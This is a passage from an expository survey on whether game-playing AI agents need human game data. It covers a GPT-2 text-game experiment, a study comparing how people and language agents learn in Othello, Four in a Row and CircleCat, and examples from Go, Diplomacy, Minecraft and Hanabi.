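| One-tenth | 18.5% | 21.8% |

The updated model used a tenth of the human moves and still beat the fixed model, which used all of them. Its lead is probably smaller than it looks, because the published scores for the ten games average 20.8%, not 21.8%.

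Learning during play made up for the missing human moves, but the human moves still helped. Removing nine-tenths of them lowered the fixed model's score by 1.6 percentage points and the updated model's by about 3.2, judging from the individual game scores. A single game, *Inhumane*, accounts for more than half of each drop. Every version used some human moves.

The improvement also depended on which new moves GPT-2 learned from. The best version favoured moves that raised the score or took the player to a different location, which it identified from the game's internal data. Updating GPT-2 without selecting among the new moves lowered the average to 19.1%, even with all the human moves. Methods that used only rewards or estimated values reached 20.6% to 20.9%, barely above the fixed model. The experiments date from 2023 and used a model that is now very old, so the exact amounts may not apply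 to current models.

### What people learn in ten games

People can change how they play after very little experience. Guo and colleagues studied this in three games that each have a tempting but often poor move. In a small version of Othello, beginners tend to flip as many discs as possible, even when this leaves them with few good moves later. The other games were Four in a Row and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat before it reaches the edge of the board. The participants had not recently played the game they were given, and each finished at least 11 rounds of it.

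The researchers measured how much better each chosen move was than the tempting one. They used a solver or similar program to give every legal move a value V, then converted the values into shares:

P(a) = exp(V(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(V(b)/τ)

A player's score is the average of P(chosen move) − P(tempting move), where P is a move's share and τ controls how strongly differences in value affect the shares. Suppose three moves have values of 0, 1 and 2, the tempting move is the one worth 0, and τ = 1. Their shares are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so choosing the best move scores 0.58 and choosing the tempting move scores 0.

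The typical participant improved within the first two groups of five games. More detailed measures support this in Othello, where 10 of 11 people made better choices in critical positions by their last three games. If the changes had been random, that many people would improve in only about 1 in 170 experiments. The evidence that they learned to keep more moves available is weaker, because only 7 of 11 improved. The median win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row and stayed the same in the other two games, so wins and losses alone would not have shown most of the learning.

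Guo and colleagues also collected 128 games from each of four language agents designed to improve through experience. These agents store lessons from earlier games in writing, without further training of the network on the game. They sometimes played better for a while, but the gains did not last. The researchers found four problems:

- Some agents could not work out the position after a move. In its 50th game of Four in a Row, one agent chose what it thought was a winning move, but it had pictured the board incorrectly and lost.
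- They compared the later consequences of moves badly. In CircleCat, they often blocked the nearest exit and left others open.
- They did not turn good advice into action. One agent's notes told it to close shared escape routes early, but it waited until the cat was next to the edge.
- They repeated mistakes after writing about them. The same agent's notes grew by about a tenth after that loss, yet in the next game the cat escaped through the same square.

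These results show that storing advice from experience is not enough to change an agent's play. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out agents trained by reinforcement learning on the games, so the results do not show that agents in general learn more slowly than people. They also point to a kind of human data that most of the datasets above did not use, which is one person's games in order. Removing account names to protect players' privacy can destroy this information.

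### A temporary aid or a lasting source?

In some games, the evidence suggests that human data only helps an agent get started, until it can learn more from its own play. In others, human games seem to contain information that self-play cannot produce.

In two-player zero-sum games, the evidence mostly suggests that agents can learn to play well without human data. Without human games, AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier versions of AlphaGo, and DORA beat the best human players in two-player Diplomacy. Pokémon agents are also relying less on human data, and the winner of the first-generation competition cut its share to 10%. But records of players' teams still help an agent guess what an opponent is hiding, so human data can remain useful for beating particular people even when an agent could learn sound play without it.

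Minecraft also fits the first view, though less clearly. The game can reward an agent for finding a diamond, so human play is not necessary in principle. OpenAI's agent needed human play to reach any of the rewards, but a better exploration method might remove that need.

The case for human data is stronger in games where players have to cooperate. DORA was very strong in two-player games, but in seven-player games with people it scored only half as much as the agents with a human anchor. The need for human game records varies, however. In Overcooked, practice with varied artificial partners worked well, and agents trained with Off-Belief Learning arrived at a common Hanabi convention without human records.

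The information also doesn't have to come from recorded games, since the best Hanabi hybrid used conventions that players had written down. Human input is more fundamental to tasks such as those in the playroom, because success means doing what people want.

It is unclear whether agents need human data to play social deduction games well. The 2024 agent matched ordinary players without human game records, but its language model had learned from human writing, so the result does not show that an agent could learn to talk and persuade from self-play alone. Human games seem to help agents more with playing like people than with playing well. People found MaKTO much harder to recognise as an AI than GPT-4o, while the specialised rewards in Zhang and colleagues' study improved strategy much more than human-like play.

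A direct test would be to train one of two copies of the same language model on human games, then train both with the same rewards and opponents. Both would then play with people who had not played with either agent before. If they won equally often, the human games would have influenced the agent's style but added little to its strength.
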